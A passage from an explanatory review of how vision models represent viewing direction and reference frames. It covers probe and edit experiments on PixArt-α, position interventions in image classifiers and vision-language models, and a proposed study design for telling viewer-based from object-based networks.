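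4. Repeat with edits to other parts of the activations.

In a second version, Ding shifted the coordinates to those of the opposite direction instead of averaging them.

| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the direction plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove six other dimensions with similar variance | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
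| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Turn the direction plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Make a shift of the same size in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

The second control, removing six other dimensions, is the most useful. It disturbed the network's output almost four times as much as removing the plane did, but barely affected the decoded direction. The effect of removing the plane on decoded direction therefore isn't just general damage, and later blocks get much of their information about direction through the plane.

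Turning the plane didn't give later blocks the opposite direction. At block 7, the decoded angle was about 90 degrees from both the old direction and the new one, and in the blocks after that it moved back towards the old one. Ding edited only the activations at the spheres, so later blocks could probably recover the original direction from the shadows and the floor.

Ding then tried to turn the generated view. Ding first searched for the noise from which PixArt-α would reproduce each of 16 pictures, which worked well for 8. Ding then regenerated those 8 while holding the plane's coordinates at a direction 90 or 180 degrees from the original, and measured the resulting view by finding the most similar render of the same scene. The view never moved by more than about 7 degrees, but the material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed.

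A second method changed the picture itself at every step of the generation, in whatever way brought the probe's prediction closer to the target. The prediction could come within 10 degrees of the target, but the camera stayed where it was. The spheres changed colour instead, because the probe read from them and recolouring them was the easiest way to alter its prediction. They covered 5 per cent of the picture and received 42 per cent of the change.

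Later blocks of PixArt-α depend on its plane for information about direction, but Ding established this with more decoders, and it is still unclear what those blocks do with the information. The plane doesn't control the viewpoint of the generated picture, where one would most expect an effect.

### Why the plane fits both frames

Viewing direction relative to a pair of objects is part of their pose, and a system can store pose with either kind of frame. Decoding viewing direction therefore doesn't identify which kind the system uses.

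The shared plane doesn't identify it either. Suppose a network stores only the viewer-based positions of the two spheres on the floor, with one axis running across the camera's line of sight and the other along it. If the spheres are a distance d apart, then by the definition of α the position of one minus the position of the other is

(d cos α, d sin α)

This is the same circle. A network with viewer-based positions and no separate record of pose would have a plane like the one Ding found, as long as its activations varied linearly with position. An object-based network that stored α as a cosine and a sine would also have such a plane.

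The weak fit for single spheres slightly favours the viewer-based explanation. If a network encoded the pair's pose in the same way at both spheres, subtracting one sphere's activations from the other's would remove that information. But the nearer sphere also looks bigger and casts its shadow differently, so a network could produce the same pattern by comparing the spheres' appearances, without representing coordinates in any frame.

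### One masked autoencoder, two verdicts

In Ding's study, the masked autoencoder had the smallest error outside the training range, but in Mason and colleagues' mental rotation study, a masked autoencoder failed at every layer. Both results can be true because the two studies tested for different information and read it from different places.

Ding kept the activations from two known locations separate, while Mason and colleagues averaged activations over every patch in the image. Suppose that when one sphere is nearer than the other, its activations contain a pattern v and the other's contain −v. Their difference is 2v, which a probe can read easily, but their average is zero. A network that encodes direction mainly as a contrast between locations would therefore do well on Ding's test, but Mason and colleagues' average would lose the information. This explanation is plausible for a masked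 autoencoder, because training it to fill in missing patches rewards keeping local detail.

The mental rotation task is also harder. Ding's probe estimated one angle for a pair of spheres that looked much the same in every scene. Telling a block figure from its mirror image requires knowing how the blocks are arranged as well as the viewpoint. The angle could be decodable from a network's features even if the arrangement is not. Rerunning the mental rotation task with a classifier that receives the patches separately would show how much of the failure comes from averaging them.

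Rankings of networks also depend on such choices. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) compared 31 networks by matching individual patches between pictures of an object in different poses. Similarity between patches followed pose best at an intermediate depth for rendered pictures and in deeper layers for real photographs. On the photographs, a 21-million-parameter version of DINOv3 also beat a 1.1-billion-parameter version of DINOv2. A claim that a network does or does not represent pose is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the layer, the patches and the task.

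### Interventions on position

PixArt-α doesn't perform recognition, so it can't show whether recognition depends on a spatial code. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* tests this in image classifiers. Near the start of each network, about 20 features encode each patch's row and column in the picture. When the researchers moved these features between patches of the same picture, giving patches the wrong positions, accuracy dropped by 24 to 31 percentage points more than in a control. The control replaced each patch's features with those from the same place in another picture, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In one case, scrambling the positions changed the classification from coffee pot to water jug, although the pixels were the same.

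This is strong evidence that these classifiers use viewer-based positions early on. It isn't evidence against an object-based frame in later layers.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, tested edits that should produce a specific wrong answer. They placed many objects at each point of a four-by-four grid and recorded the activations at the word for the object in the question. They averaged these activations over objects to get a pattern for each location. Then, using photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another, they replaced one location's pattern with that of the opposite side. Across 11 vision-language models, this reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of 64.6 per cent of cases, compared with 29.5 per cent for random patterns of the same size.

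The patterns formed a rough grid like the picture's, so they are viewer-based. As with the swaps by Cui and colleagues, none of these edits changes an object's orientation while keeping its position fixed. Such an edit would best separate the two frames.

### A study that joins behaviour and internals

The upright mug from the earlier example has its centre at (4, 2) and the dot at (7, 2). Two networks both store the mug's pose, but one stores the dot's viewer-based position and the other stores its position on the mug, (3, 0). An experimenter changes only the stored angle, from 0 to 90 degrees anticlockwise, and then has each network mark the dot in the picture and on a drawing of an upright mug.

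| Network | Stored position of the dot | Mark in the picture | Mark on the upright drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-based | (7, 2) | (7, 2), correct | (0, −3), wrong |
| Object-based | (3, 0) | (4, 5), wrong | (3, 0), correct |

The viewer-based network needs the angle only for the drawing, where it now puts the dot directly below the mug's centre. The object-based network needs the angle only for the picture, where it now puts the dot above the centre. Like damage to half of a code, the edit can therefore separate networks that gave identical answers beforehand.

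None of the published studies described here has combined such an edit with a full set of behavioural tests. A study that did so would have four parts.

**Networks with known frames.** Researchers would first need networks whose reference frame they had set themselves. They could train pairs of networks that differ only in one middle layer, which would store positions relative to the viewer in one network and relative to the object in the other. In both networks, this layer would also have to hold the object's pose, and all later processing would have to pass through it. Existing designs could add variety. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) describes a small classifier that undoes a digit's rotation internally before classifying it. Although it was trained only on rotations of up to 72 degrees either way, its accuracy was nearly constant over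 the full circle, while an otherwise similar network without this step did much worse at new angles. The model by Khazoum and colleagues would provide a mixed case because it represents parts explicitly but describes them in the viewer's directions.

Every network would take the same behavioural tests. It would name objects in new poses, tell them from their mirror images, and mark a dot's position both in the picture and on an upright drawing. There would also be a neglect test, in which the network learns to ignore the left of upright shapes and is then tested on the same shapes upside down. The researchers should train the networks until they score about equally on ordinary pictures, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for a difference in reference frame.

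Separate linear probes would test whether pose, viewer-based positions and object-based positions can be recovered from single patches and from averages of patches. The test objects should be new, and some poses should lie outside the training range. Each probe would be compared with a decoder that uses only measured outlines and shadows, and with a probe on the network's input. Many of the objects must be rotated, because gain-modulated units, like those in Deneve and Pouget's network, can look object-based when every object is upright.

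**Edits that predict errors.** The researchers would write down where they expect each wrong mark before changing the stored angle. They would make edits of the same size in unrelated directions, and check that the new activations resemble those for a mug that really has turned. They should also look for other places where the network stores the angle, since later blocks in PixArt-α recovered the direction that Ding tried to replace. If the edit changes neither mark, the network may not use that record of the angle, and the result doesn't favour either frame.

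One group could build the networks and another could try to identify their frames without being told. The second group would guess first from the behavioural tests, then add the probes and finally the edits. With 20 networks of each kind, random guessing would get about 20 of the 40 right, and the improvement at each stage would measure how much that kind of evidence adds. If the group did well, it could use the same procedure on networks whose frame nobody chose, such as DINOv2 or an ordinary image classifier.
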